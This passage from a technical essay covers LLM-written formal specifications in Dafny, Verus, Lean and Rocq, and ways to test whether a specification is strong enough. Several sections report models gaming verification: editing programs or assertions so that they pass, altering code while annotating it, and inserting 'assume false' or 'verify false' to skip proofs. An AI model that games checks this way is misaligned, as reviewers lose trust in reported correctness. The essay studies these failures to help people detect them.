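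Sometimes the requirement is to agree with existing software. Bitcoin participants have to make the same decisions about which transactions are valid, so a formal version has to match even the odd details. *Bitcoin's 21 Million Limit Doesn't Enforce Itself*, from the newsletter inbitcoinwetrust, describes engineer Keagan McClelland's project to formalize parts of Bitcoin in Lean. In October 2026, McClelland reported 100,000 random comparisons with Bitcoin Core, the software that many participants run, and no disagreements on the selected behaviors. McClelland's original model included an assumption that looked reasonable but didn't match the behavior it was supposed to reproduce.

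Bitcoin Core also shows the main weakness of this kind of specification. In 2018, its developers found a bug that could have let someone create coins outside the authorized schedule. If a team had already rewritten the software and proved that the new version agreed with the old one, the new version would have had the bug too. A team can specify a different answer for the inputs that trigger a bug, but only if it knows about the bug.

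Requiring new code to agree with the old program can also be too strict. If an old search function was allowed to return any match and happened to return the second, a new version that returns the first fails the specification. Someone has to decide which details of the old behavior users depend on, and for a large program that may take a lot of the effort the method was meant to save.

A new feature has no earlier version to serve as its specification. Theorem argues that as software grows, much of the work on a feature is transforming existing features, so its specification follows easily from theirs. That is plausible for internal restructuring, but if a shop adds refunds to its billing system, the existing code doesn't determine who should get one.

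### Reading the specification off the code

The last option is to give a model the code alone and ask what it is supposed to do. Suppose a shop intends to ship orders of $50 or more for free and otherwise charges $5. A programmer writes `>` instead of `>=`, and a model then adds the `ensures` clauses by describing the code:

```dafny
method ShippingFee(total: int) returns (fee: int)
  requires total >= 0
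  ensures total > 50 ==> fee == 0
  ensures total <= 50 ==> fee == 5
{
  if total > 50 { fee := 0; } else { fee := 5; }
}
```

Dafny accepts this, although a customer who spends exactly $50 pays a fee by mistake. The same thing happens with any program if the description is accurate. Computer scientists call the most precise description of a program's possible outputs its *strongest postcondition*, written sp(C, P) for code C and precondition P. The triple

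$$\{P\}\; C\; \{\text{sp}(C, P)\}$$

holds for every program, right or wrong. So the better a model is at describing code exactly, the less a successful proof tells anyone about whether the code is correct.

Such a specification can still show whether a later change alters the behavior, and proofs about other parts of the program can rely on it. A manager reading the second `ensures` clause might also notice the mistake about $50 orders, which would be harder to find in a long program.

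Models can also change the program while annotating it. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 303 C functions. VeriFast is particularly good at verifying programs with linked data structures in memory, but it needs many hints. In the study's introductory example, a 16-line function that appends an item to a list needs 34 lines of hints and supporting definitions.

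The models were given each function's intended behavior, in English or in VeriFast's own language, and had to add whatever else the verifier needed. VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the results. In a sample of failures, 94% of the errors came from unfamiliarity with this type of verifier, not from faulty reasoning about the program. The strongest model tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current models would probably do much better.

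The models in the study always had a statement of the intended behavior, so the study doesn't test whether models can infer a specification from code alone. Even with that statement, they changed what the code does in about 9% of cases and changed the meaning of the precondition or postcondition in about 8%. Anyone who has a model annotate existing code should therefore check that the model hasn't changed the code, because otherwise the verifier may accept a program that differs from the one in use.

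The list example also shows how weak a specification for existing code can be. The precondition is that the function receives a list without cycles, and the postcondition is that it returns one. A function that returned the original list without adding the new item would satisfy this specification. As with the fuzz tests, the proof is mostly about memory safety.

### When the model describes a different program

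A model that reads code may also rely on what it already knows about similar programs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case from SysMoBench, a benchmark in which models write TLA+ specifications of real systems. The researchers asked Claude to specify the Raft implementation in Etcd, a distributed database. Raft is a published algorithm for keeping several servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

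The fault is almost the reverse of the one in the shipping example. The Raft paper's specification came from people who had thought carefully about what the algorithm should do, so it would be a good standard for Etcd, but somebody would have to prove that Etcd's code meets it. It is misleading as a description of Etcd, because a proof about it applies only to the published algorithm.

Smaller errors are harder to notice. In a specification of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, a language model stored the votes received from other servers as a set. This kept old votes alongside new ones, whereas the real code overwrites a server's old vote. Specifications from the leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on conformance to the code.

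Formalizing code is nevertheless a good way to find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software kits in Lean and sometimes TLA+, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Models couldn't find bugs this way if they only described what code does. Names, comments and the way other code calls a function give clues to what the programmer meant, and a model can notice when the code does something else.

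### How often can a model infer the missing rule?

A December 2026 experiment, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, gives some idea of how far those clues go. It deals with *logic bugs*, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. These bugs often cause no crash, so a proof that the program doesn't crash can miss them.

The test set was 21 known bugs in four open-source projects, including the database SQLite and the image library image-png. Claude Mythos 5 received the code from before each fix and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, with three runs per bug. A bug counted as found if any input gave different results in the faulty and repaired versions. In half the trials the model had to infer the violated rule from the code, and in the others the researchers supplied it.

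They compared four methods. In *code review*, the model works as an agent and looks for mistakes. In an *informal correctness proof*, it argues in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules, with no machine checking the argument. The other two use specialized tools: fuzzing, and *symbolic execution*, which analyzes many possible inputs at once by treating them as unknowns. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* gives the results:

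| Method | Bugs found, rule inferred | Bugs found, rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the tool |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The model could show that the code broke the relevant rule every time it was given that rule, but missed 13 of the 21 bugs when it wasn't. If a model had written formal specifications for the same code, many would probably have omitted the relevant rule, and a verifier could then have accepted the faulty code.

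The jump from 8 to 21 exaggerates how much a specification would help in practice. The researchers knew which rule each bug violated and gave the model that rule, which also told it where to look. Someone writing a specification before finding the bug has to think of that rule among many others. But the model may have remembered some of the older bugs from its training data, so 8 could be too high for unfamiliar code.

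Newer models are better at inferring the rules. When reviewing code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain part of this improvement, since the newest models, when asked, recognized most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024. But on the nine bugs that no model recognized, the scores still rose from 0 to 1 to 5.

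The informal proofs also uncovered bugs that were not known in advance. They exposed over 100 in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs, called eBPF programs, can safely run in the kernel. They also revealed several dozen problems in the Rust compiler, one of which let supposedly safe code access memory that the program had already released. Both the checker and the compiler exist to enforce safety rules, so their purpose is unusually clear, which may have made the rules easier to infer.

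For other software, a person may be able to state the most important rule in a sentence. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives one for a blockchain design: any transaction that the network accepts must be able to pay at least its processing fees when it runs. Proving this in Rocq for a model of the design took four person-weeks in July 2025, and the company now thinks that agents could do over 95% of the proof. The design deliberately lets some accounts spend from the reserve that normally covers those fees. An AI model given only the code would have to guess whether that exception was intended or a bug.

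## How a weak specification lets wrong code pass

A verifier checks code only against its specification, so code that breaks a rule missing from the specification can still pass. In the leftmost-search example, the original specification allows exactly one answer for each sorted array and number. Each version below weakens that specification in a different way, and Dafny accepts the incorrect program shown with it.

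### Six weakened versions of one specification

The simplest failure is to leave out the postcondition.

```dafny
method Leftmost(a: array<int>, k: int) returns (pos: int)
  requires Sorted(a)
{
  return 7;
}
```

If a method's name suggests a search but its specification doesn't state what the result should be, Dafny cannot check that the method returns the right result. *VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026) reports an extreme case from tests of tools that write specifications for Java methods. With one combination of prompt and model, the verifier accepted the outputs for 255 of 662 methods, but all 255 were the original program with no specification added.

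A postcondition may also do no more than limit the range of the result.

```dafny
method Leftmost(a: array<int>, k: int) returns (pos: int)
  requires Sorted(a)
  ensures -1 <= pos < a.Length
{
  return -1;
}
```

Every correct answer satisfies this clause, and it rules out some errors, such as a position past the end of the array. But a program that never finds anything also satisfies it. Misu and colleagues give a similar example, a specification that a model wrote for a method that swaps upper and lower case. It requires a lowercase letter to become an uppercase letter, but not the same letter, so turning "a" into "Q" is allowed. If the input is an uppercase letter, it allows any result.

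The third version keeps most of the original postcondition and drops only the last clause, which says that no earlier position holds k.

```dafny
method Leftmost(a: array<int>, k: int) returns (pos: int)
  requires Sorted(a)
  ensures pos == -1 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != k
  ensures pos != -1 ==> 0 <= pos < a.Length && a[pos] == k
{
  pos := a.Length - 1;
  while pos >= 0 && a[pos] != k
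    invariant -1 <= pos < a.Length
    invariant forall i :: pos < i < a.Length ==> a[i] != k
    decreases pos
  {
    pos := pos - 1;
  }
}
```

The program searches from the right, so for [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and k = 20 it returns 3 instead of 1. A missing clause like this is hard to spot in review because the remaining clauses are correct, and the program is also correct whenever the array has no repeats. *VerusEval*, by Wang and colleagues, gives an example involving a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. The generated specification requires the right length but doesn't require the list to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it accepts [9].

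In the fourth version the postcondition is complete, but no input satisfies the precondition.

```dafny
method Leftmost(a: array<int>, k: int) returns (pos: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i <= j < a.Length ==> a[i] < a[j]
  ensures pos == -1 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != k
  ensures pos != -1 ==> 0 <= pos < a.Length && a[pos] == k
  ensures pos != -1 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < pos ==> a[i] != k
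{
  return 0;
}
```

Only an empty array satisfies the second `requires` clause, although the clause looks like a description of a sorted array without repeats. The clause lets i and j be the same position, and no number is less than itself. The first clause excludes empty arrays, so no input meets both clauses and any program passes. In a larger verified project, someone would probably find the mistake because Dafny would reject every ordinary call to the method. Test methods like those of Faria and colleagues would expose it for the same reason. A benchmark problem that consists of one method and no callers produces no such errors.

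The fifth version hides an empty requirement behind a good name.

```dafny
predicate IsLeftmost(a: array<int>, k: int, pos: int)
{
  0 <= pos || pos < a.Length
}

method Leftmost(a: array<int>, k: int) returns (pos: int)
  requires Sorted(a)
  ensures IsLeftmost(a, k, pos)
{
  return 7;
}
```

In `IsLeftmost`, the writer typed "or" instead of "and". Every integer is either at least zero or below the length of the array, so the predicate is always true. Even with "and", it would only require `pos` to be within the array's bounds. Someone who reads only the method sees `ensures IsLeftmost(a, k, pos)` and has no reason to suspect a problem. Reviewing a specification therefore means reading the definition of every predicate it uses.

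The last version describes faulty code accurately. Suppose the programmer is used to a language that numbers positions from one.

```dafny
method Leftmost(a: array<int>, k: int) returns (pos: int)
  requires Sorted(a)
  ensures pos == -1 ==> forall i :: 1 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != k
  ensures pos != -1 ==> 1 <= pos < a.Length && a[pos] == k
  ensures pos != -1 ==> forall i :: 1 <= i < pos ==> a[i] != k
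{
  pos := 1;
  while pos < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= pos
    invariant forall i :: 1 <= i < pos && i < a.Length ==> a[i] != k
  {
    if a[pos] == k { return pos; }
    pos := pos + 1;
  }
  return -1;
}
```

For the array [20, 30] and k = 20, the program returns -1 because it skips the first element. The flawed specification is as detailed as the original and allows only one answer for each input, so a check for missing or trivial clauses would find nothing. This program would fail verification against the original specification, and a correct program would fail against the flawed one, which is therefore over-strong as well as weak.

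### Unproved assumptions and altered questions

In all six examples the proof is valid, and the fault lies in what it proves. The opposite can also happen, with a faithful specification and no real proof. Any of the wrong programs above would pass with the full original specification if its body began like this:

```dafny
  assume {:axiom} false;
```

This works like `assume(false)` in Verus. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) mentions two attributes with a similar effect: `{:axiom}`, which makes Dafny take a statement as given, and `{:verify false}`, which turns off checking. A text search finds all of these, and a project can ban them from generated code. Faria and colleagues also told their models not to use `decreases *`, which turns off the termination check, and not to delete test assertions.

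A text search is little help in finding weak specifications. It can find a method with no `ensures` clause, but the other five examples contain no construct that a project could ban.

A model can also change what it was asked to prove. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on C programs containing an assertion, asking them to add whatever the verifier needed to prove it. The models sometimes edited the program or the assertion. When the researchers stopped counting those answers as successes, measured accuracy fell by about 20% on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows how much an evaluation can overstate success if it checks only whether the verifier accepts the answer.

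Not all of these edits were attempts to get past the verifier. In one case, a model turned a global variable into a macro, probably out of coding habit, and the program's results stayed the same. In another, the model changed an assertion that every element of an array is 0 to allow a 1 wherever the position satisfied a certain condition. The new assertion happens to be equivalent to the old one, because the program limits the array to fewer than 100,000 elements and no position that small satisfies the condition. Xu and colleagues present this edit as cheating, and it did replace the original assertion with one that was easier to prove.

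Such edits are easy to detect when the user supplied the program and its assertions. Xu and colleagues compared the structure of the code before and after, and checked that every original assertion was still there. If the model wrote the specification itself, there is no original to compare it with.

### What 99.1% "verified" meant in one pipeline

Vempaty and colleagues show how little a verification rate can say on its own. They reproduced a pipeline that Li and colleagues had published in 2025, in which a model writes Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7, taking ten samples for each problem, and checked the output at three levels:

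1. Dafny accepts the program.
2. The program has at least one `ensures` clause.
3. At least one `ensures` clause refers to a predicate or function defined in a separate specification file.

The third level is a rule that the researchers had developed for their own system, VCG, which keeps specifications and code in different files. For a method with postcondition clauses $E_1, \dots, E_n$ and a specification file S, the rule is:

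$$n \ge 1 \;\land\; \exists i.\; \mathrm{Ids}(E_i) \cap \mathrm{Preds}(S) \neq \emptyset$$

Ids(E) is the set of names that a clause uses, and Preds(S) is the set of predicates and functions that the file defines. The check takes under 10 milliseconds because it only reads the text and doesn't call a solver. It is meant to catch files that define a good predicate the method never uses. In an early audit of VCG, about 27% of the components that Dafny accepted failed this check.

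In the table, the first column of figures is a share of all samples, and the other two are shares of the accepted ones.

| Benchmark | Accepted by Dafny | Any postcondition | Meets the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 1,625 of 1,640 programs, and only 86 of those had any postcondition. Only 1,519 of the 1,640 programs passed HumanEval's own tests, so at least 106 of the accepted programs were wrong. At least 355 of the accepted programs, more than a fifth, failed an extended set of tests.

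These figures do not measure how often models cheat, because the model was following an example in its prompt. The researchers copied that prompt from the original pipeline, and it contains an example method with no postcondition and a main program full of `expect` statements. Dafny assumes that an `expect` statement holds during verification and checks it only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a fault in the metric, not in the pipeline, and note that they tested only one model and did not separate the effect of the prompt from other causes.

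The 1.9% is also a poor estimate of how many programs had a meaningful specification, because the rule depends on a convention about files. The original, faithful specification of `Leftmost` would fail the rule because its `ensures` clauses state their conditions directly instead of using a named predicate. The version with the always-true `IsLeftmost` would pass if the predicate were in the specification file. The 5.3% figure is more useful for judging this pipeline, because a program with no postcondition cannot have a proof that its output is right.

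On HumanEval, samples with a postcondition passed the tests 14 percentage points less often than those without one. This doesn't show that writing postconditions lowers the pass rate, because the model may have written them mainly for harder problems.

VCG enforces the rule on everything it produces, but wrong programs still pass verification. Hidden tests failed 11.5% of the fully verified samples (124 of 1,080) on a set of beginners' exercises in Rust, and 14.8% (229 of 1,545) on the LeetCode problems in *VeriContest*. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the test set-up, but predicates that omit part of the requirement are an obvious possible cause. Even among the 1,316 verified LeetCode samples that passed the tests, only 535 (41%) had specifications that passed *VeriContest*'s own checks.

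### Weak specifications among accepted ones

Misu and colleagues studied the same problem in Java on a larger scale. They collected nearly 15,000 specifications that a verifier had accepted, from several tools and six language models, and tested each against correct outputs and deliberately altered ones. Only 35.6% accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and also rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones. About a quarter of the specifications scored zero because they had no postcondition or the model had changed the code. Another 18.9% accepted every correct output but rejected fewer than a quarter of the altered ones.

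The collection includes a lot of output from older and smaller models, so these percentages are probably too pessimistic for current models. Completely trivial specifications seem to be rare in some settings (104 of 7,081 accepted files in *VerusEval*). Partly weak ones are more dangerous because they look like real specifications.

Specifications that restate faulty code may be a bigger problem than ones that say too little. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 903 wrong programs people had submitted to programming contests. Three models wrote specifications from the problem description and the C code, without being told that the code was wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail.

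The verifier nevertheless accepted the wrong program in 185 cases, about 11% of those in which the specification was a valid C annotation. The researchers used test cases to classify 111 of these specifications as "misled", meaning that they followed the faulty code, and 74 as too weak to expose the bug. GPT-5.5 had the fewest false acceptances, 33, but 27 of them came from misled specifications. The classification is approximate, since it agreed only moderately with human judgments on a sample, but it suggests that stronger models mostly stop writing specifications that are too weak before they stop copying the code's mistakes.

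A rejection was weak evidence that the model had specified the requirement correctly. For each model, the researchers classified only about a quarter of the 903 programs' specifications as faithful. Many other programs failed verification because their specifications were wrong in some other way or too complicated for the tools. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the models' best performance is probably higher.

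### Why weak specifications arise without any intent to deceive

A weak specification is easier to prove. If a postcondition Q implies a weaker one, Q′, then any program that meets Q also meets Q′:

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\} \;\text{ and }\; Q \Rightarrow Q' \quad\text{give}\quad \{P\}\; C\; \{Q'\}$$

Every program that meets a specification also meets a weaker version of it, but some programs meet only the weaker version. Restricting the precondition also weakens a specification. An approach that keeps whatever verifies will therefore tend to collect weak specifications, even if the model that writes them does not weaken them deliberately.

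Repair loops can make this problem worse. Suppose a model writes the full specification of `Leftmost` together with the program that searches from the right, and Dafny reports that it can't prove the last `ensures` clause. The model can correct the program or delete the clause. Deleting the clause takes one edit and is certain to remove the error, while a new search may need new invariants and several more attempts. The error message doesn't show which repair is right, since a missing hint would produce the same message. If the loop stops as soon as Dafny accepts the code, it counts either repair as a success.

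This can happen without any intent, as it does with Houdini, an older tool that uses no language model. Houdini fills in templates to create many candidate clauses, then deletes those the verifier refutes. The verifier assumes preconditions, so it never refutes them, and contradictory ones accumulate. Misu and colleagues found that Houdini had the highest acceptance rate of all the tools they tested, but in 90.7% of its accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input.

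Language models also score higher by this measure when they are given less information about the requirement. When Wang, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to write specifications for correct programs, 36.6% of the specifications verified if the model was given only the code, compared with 25.2% if it was also given the problem description. One problem defines a growing diamond of cells step by step and asks for the number of cells at step n. Given only the code, the model copied the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1 into the postcondition, so the proof was immediate. When it also had the description, it defined the count step by step, and the verifier couldn't prove that this count always equals the formula. The second specification was closer to the requirement, but an evaluation based on acceptance would record it as a failure.

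Comparisons between tools can go wrong for the same reason. In *VerusEval*, Wang and colleagues ran two systems with GPT-4o. AutoVerus had a slightly higher acceptance rate than StarVerus (77.0% of files versus 73.4%), but about 13% of its files had a postcondition that was provably always true, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus.

Coding agents can write stronger specifications when they get feedback on specification strength. Misu and colleagues gave agents a tool that scores how well a specification separates correct outputs from altered ones. On the harder of two benchmarks, the share of tasks with a verified specification that met the target score rose from 25% to 41% for Codex and from 23% to 28% for Claude Code. Claude Code's acceptance rate fell from 68% to 45%, largely because stronger postconditions were harder to prove within its limit of ten tool calls. The acceptance rate alone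 would therefore suggest that the tool made Claude Code worse, and it is misleading in the same way when used as a training reward.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tried a different remedy. They let the repair loop stop despite failed verification if a second model judged the specification faithful. Across the three models, the share of wrong programs with a faithful specification rose from 25% to 29%. GPT-5.5 did best after one round of repair and then got worse, perhaps because further repairs changed the specification to better match the faulty code.

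A team can prevent that drift by freezing the specification before the repairs begin and rejecting any answer that alters it. But an over-strong specification will then block correct code until somebody changes the specification. A reviewer should therefore check each change to a `requires` or `ensures` clause, or to a predicate that one of them uses, separately from changes to code and hints.

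## Testing whether a specification is strong enough

A team can test a specification much like a program, by choosing an input and checking which results the specification accepts. Take the leftmost search with the array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and k = 20. The right answer is 1, so the other five results from -1 to 4 are wrong. The table shows how the original postcondition and two weakened versions from the previous section handle these results. "Any match" drops the requirement that no earlier position holds k, and "range bound" only requires a result from -1 to the last position.

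| Postcondition | -1 | 0 | 1 (right) | 2 | 3 | 4 | Wrong results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | 5 of 5 |
| Any match | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects | 3 of 5 |
| Range bound | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | 0 of 5 |

The score depends on the input and on which wrong results one tries. With only -1, 0 and 4, "any match" would look as strong as the original. The specification that described the faulty search starting at position 1 gets a perfect score here because the first element isn't 20, but for [20, 30] and k = 20, it accepts -1 and rejects the right answer, 0.

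Asking a model whether a specification matches its description is quicker than building tests, but the model judge in Agarwal and colleagues' study accepted 26% of the wrong specifications. The checks below take more work and give stronger evidence.

### Proving that a specification is trivial

The cheapest check needs no examples. In VerusEval, their framework for evaluating Verus specifications, Wang and colleagues have the verifier try to prove that no input satisfies the precondition P, or that every output satisfies the postcondition Q:

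$$P \equiv \text{false} \qquad\qquad Q \equiv \text{true}$$

If either proof succeeds, the specification is trivial. Here is the check for the impossible precondition from the previous section, written as a Dafny lemma:

```dafny
lemma NoValidInput(a: array<int>)
  requires a.Length > 0
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i <= j < a.Length ==> a[i] < a[j]
  ensures false
{
  assert a[0] < a[0];
}
```

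Without the hint in the `assert` line, Dafny would probably miss the contradiction, because nothing else in the lemma mentions a particular element to which it could apply the second `requires` clause. The precondition may therefore be unsatisfiable even if the proof attempt fails. A single valid input shows that the precondition is satisfiable, and finding one is usually easier than finding the right hint.

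This check can expose three of the six faulty specifications in the previous section: the one without a postcondition, the one with the impossible precondition, and the one with the always-true predicate. It misses the range bound because that specification isn't quite trivial. Few accepted specifications are trivial (about 1.5% in VerusEval), so passing is weak evidence of strength. The check is still worth running because it needs only the specification.

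### Running the specification on right and wrong outputs

Counting rejected results is more informative when it is automated over thousands of cases. *VeriContest* uses a tool called Post2Exe to translate a Verus postcondition into ordinary Rust and run it on input-output pairs. If the postcondition accepts a wrong output, it is too weak, and the pair shows a case it fails to rule out.

The benchmark's creators needed plausible wrong outputs, and they produced them in three ways:

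- A model wrote five subtly faulty versions of each correct program. The creators kept those that passed some of the tests but not all.
- A standard tool made small mechanical changes to the correct program, such as swapping an operator or negating a condition.
- Where these gave too few wrong outputs, a script altered the correct outputs directly, for example by adding 1 to a number or swapping two elements of a list.

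The median problem has 2,610 wrong outputs. Using both model-written and mechanical faulty programs seems worthwhile. In *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for writing postconditions, scores rose when the evaluators left out either kind, so each exposed weaknesses that the other missed. Without the model-written faults, Claude 4.5's score rose from 0.21 to 0.29.

Post2Exe could translate 854 of *VeriContest*'s 1,006 postconditions, and 60 of those accepted a wrong output. Experts had already reviewed these specifications, and each came with a program that Verus had verified and a contest site had accepted. One of the 60 was for finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, a problem similar to the leftmost search. The specification didn't require each position to be at least -1, so it accepted [-9, -8]. A reviewer could easily miss this because a search wouldn't normally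 return such values.

Two experts read each of the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe couldn't translate and found 13 more that were too weak. They had initially disagreed about 10 of those 13, so a single reviewer would probably have missed several. In one problem, the program should return an empty list only if there is no solution, but the specification always allowed an empty list. Changing "implies" to "if and only if" fixed the specification. This review and other stages led to corrections in 132 specifications, or 13.1% of the benchmark.

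Specifications are harder to run for harder problems. Post2Exe failed to translate 5% of the postconditions for easy LeetCode problems and 18% for hard ones, often because a `forall` had no explicit bounds. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble when they restated the benchmark's specifications for their own tool. They validated 658 of the 1,007 restated specifications by running them on correct and incorrect outputs. Most of the other 349 contained a quantifier that the check couldn't enumerate or had tests that didn't finish, so an agent compared them with the originals instead, checking only a sample in some groups.

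The tests should cover the precondition too. The specification with the impossible precondition has a complete postcondition, so testing the postcondition alone would give it 5 out of 5. Wang and colleagues avoid this by counting a wrong output as rejected only if the precondition allows the input. *SpecRL* (2026) has a model propose likely wrong outputs, such as off-by-one errors, and scores a Dafny specification by the share of these outputs that the specification rejects. If an input fails the precondition, *SpecRL* treats every output for it as accepted, so a needlessly narrow precondition lowers the score.

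### Which changes the tests notice

Wang and colleagues measured what such tests miss by making 943 small changes, each in a known direction, to specifications that matched their references. Their small test suites, with about 15 cases per task, detected 82% of the changes.

| Change | Effect on the specification | Changes noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower precondition | weaker | 391 of 394 |
| Looser postcondition | weaker | 334 of 415 |
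| Wider precondition | stronger | 46 of 62 |
| Stricter postcondition | stronger | 0 of 72 |

The last row has a zero because all the correct outputs in the tests came from the reference program, and Verus had already proved that essentially the same program met the stricter postcondition. Suppose a user would accept any match, the program happens to return the leftmost, and a model writes a specification that requires the leftmost. Every test based on the program's own output will pass. Adding the other acceptable answers to the tests, 2 and 3 in the example above, would reveal the extra requirement.

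Some other changes went undetected because an invalid input broke two conditions at once. In one task, the researchers deleted the condition N > 0 and no test detected the change, because every invalid input also broke a remaining condition, such as the requirement that the array have length N. They recommend that each invalid input break a different condition and each wrong output violate a different guarantee.

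### Symbolic testing

For specifications that can't run, Lahiri proposed *symbolic testing*, in which the verifier decides each case. The tester keeps the specification and replaces the method's body with a single example:

```dafny
method Leftmost(a: array<int>, k: int) returns (pos: int)
  requires Sorted(a)
  ensures pos == -1 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != k
  ensures pos != -1 ==> 0 <= pos < a.Length && a[pos] == k
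{
  assume {:axiom} a[..] == [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] && k == 20;
  assert a[0] == 10 && a[1] == 20 && a[2] == 20
      && a[3] == 20 && a[4] == 30;
  pos := 3;
}
```

The `assume` is legitimate because it only selects the input, and the assertion is a hint to the verifier. Dafny should accept the method because this is the "any match" specification, which shows that the specification allows the wrong result 3. If the missing clause is restored, Dafny reports an error.

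Lahiri scores a specification by the fraction of wrong outputs it rejects. If T₁ is the set of wrong outputs tried and T₂ the set of those that fail verification, the score is

$$\frac{|T_2|}{|T_1|}$$

On the example array, this gives 1 for the original postcondition, 0.6 for "any match" and 0 for the range bound.

Lahiri tried the method on dafny-synthesis, where Misu and colleagues had graded the model-written postconditions by hand. The tool could confirm the correct outputs for 64 of the 153 specifications, and its scores mostly agreed with the grades. But at least three specifications graded "strong" turned out to be weak. One, for a method that finds the numbers shared by two arrays, required every returned number to be in both arrays but didn't require the method to return every shared number. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], it therefore accepted [4] as well as the correct output,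 [4, 5]. The tool gave this specification a score of 0.6.

The tests also contained errors. Three specifications failed on outputs that were labeled correct but had been miscopied. One of these outputs gave the cube of 5 as 25. When a specification fails a test, it is worth checking the test before changing the specification.

A rejection is a failed proof, so it may only mean that the solver missed a proof that exists. Lahiri reduces this risk by trying wrong outputs only after Dafny has proved that the specification accepts all the correct ones. The two proofs differ in a single value, so a solver that finds one would probably find the other. Some good specifications fail the first check because the solver can't complete the proof. Confirming that 97 is prime requires it to consider every number up to 96, and a recursive definition may need one step for each element of an array.

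If a task has exactly one right answer, the tester can try to prove that any result the specification allows on this input equals 1. This is the better test for a function like the leftmost search, because one proof rules out every wrong result, including those nobody thought of. Lahiri decided against it as a general measure because it gives no credit to nearly complete specifications and fails good ones that allow several answers, such as [4, 5] and [5, 4].

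### COINS and the cost of weak provers

Yang and colleagues built COINS, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, to test Rocq specifications in a similar way. It uses the 164 HumanEval exercises. Experts wrote and cross-checked a Rocq specification for each one, which took several person-weeks. Six models then wrote their own from the description and the Python solution. Each specification goes through four stages:

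1. Rocq compiles the specification.
2. A model proves that the specification accepts the first correct example.
3. The model proves the same for all the correct examples, 756 per exercise on average.
4. The model tries to prove that the specification accepts any of ten wrong outputs. If it succeeds, the specification is too weak.

Rocq checks every proof, so an invalid proof can't make a specification look better or worse. The table gives the share of the 164 specifications that remain after each stage when Gemini 3 Pro Preview writes all the proofs.

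| Author of the specifications | Compiles | First example | All correct examples | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.05% | 60.98% | 28.05% | 28.05% |
| GPT-5 | 67.07% | 46.34% | 15.24% | 15.24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.76% | 45.12% | 14.63% | 14.63% |
| Human experts | not reported | 75.61% | 30.49% | 30.49% |

Most of the specifications that compiled and then dropped out probably did so because a proof failed, not because the specification was wrong. Only 30.49% of even the experts' specifications passed, and Gemini was the best prover of the six models. Gemini's own rate of 28.05% therefore doesn't measure how many of its specifications were good, and its closeness to the experts' rate doesn't show that Gemini wrote specifications as well as they did. The specifications that failed to compile, however, were unusable as written. The most common error was mixing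 up Rocq's types, such as its natural numbers and its integers.

A proof can fail for reasons that have little to do with the specification. In one exercise about palindromes, the specification had three conditions, and the model wrote a proof in three parts. Rocq had already solved two of the conditions automatically, so the first part ran on the wrong condition and failed.

The last stage removed no specifications from any of the six models. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that a specification that accepts all the correct examples is usually precise. But an always-true postcondition also accepts all the correct examples, so passing them can't establish strength. The hundreds of successful proofs may come mostly from easy exercises, where weak specifications are rare. The model also skipped the proof whenever it judged that the specification rejected the wrong output, so it could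 have missed some weak specifications. The 60 weak postconditions in *VeriContest* are better evidence of whether wrong outputs are worth testing.

Specifications were easier to check when part of them could run. About 40% of the experts' specifications used recursive functions that Rocq can evaluate. When the researchers wrote versions without such functions, Gemini proved noticeably less. This is a reason to write helper definitions as ordinary functions where possible, despite the risk described earlier that a model will copy them into its code.

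Current models can prove far more than the models used in COINS. Serbanuta and colleagues reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems they derived from *VeriContest*, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. The proofs were in Lean, not Rocq, but each covered every allowed input, which is generally harder than proving one example. With such a model, far fewer specifications in COINS would fail because of the prover, and the scores would depend much more on the specifications themselves.

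### Changing the code or the specification

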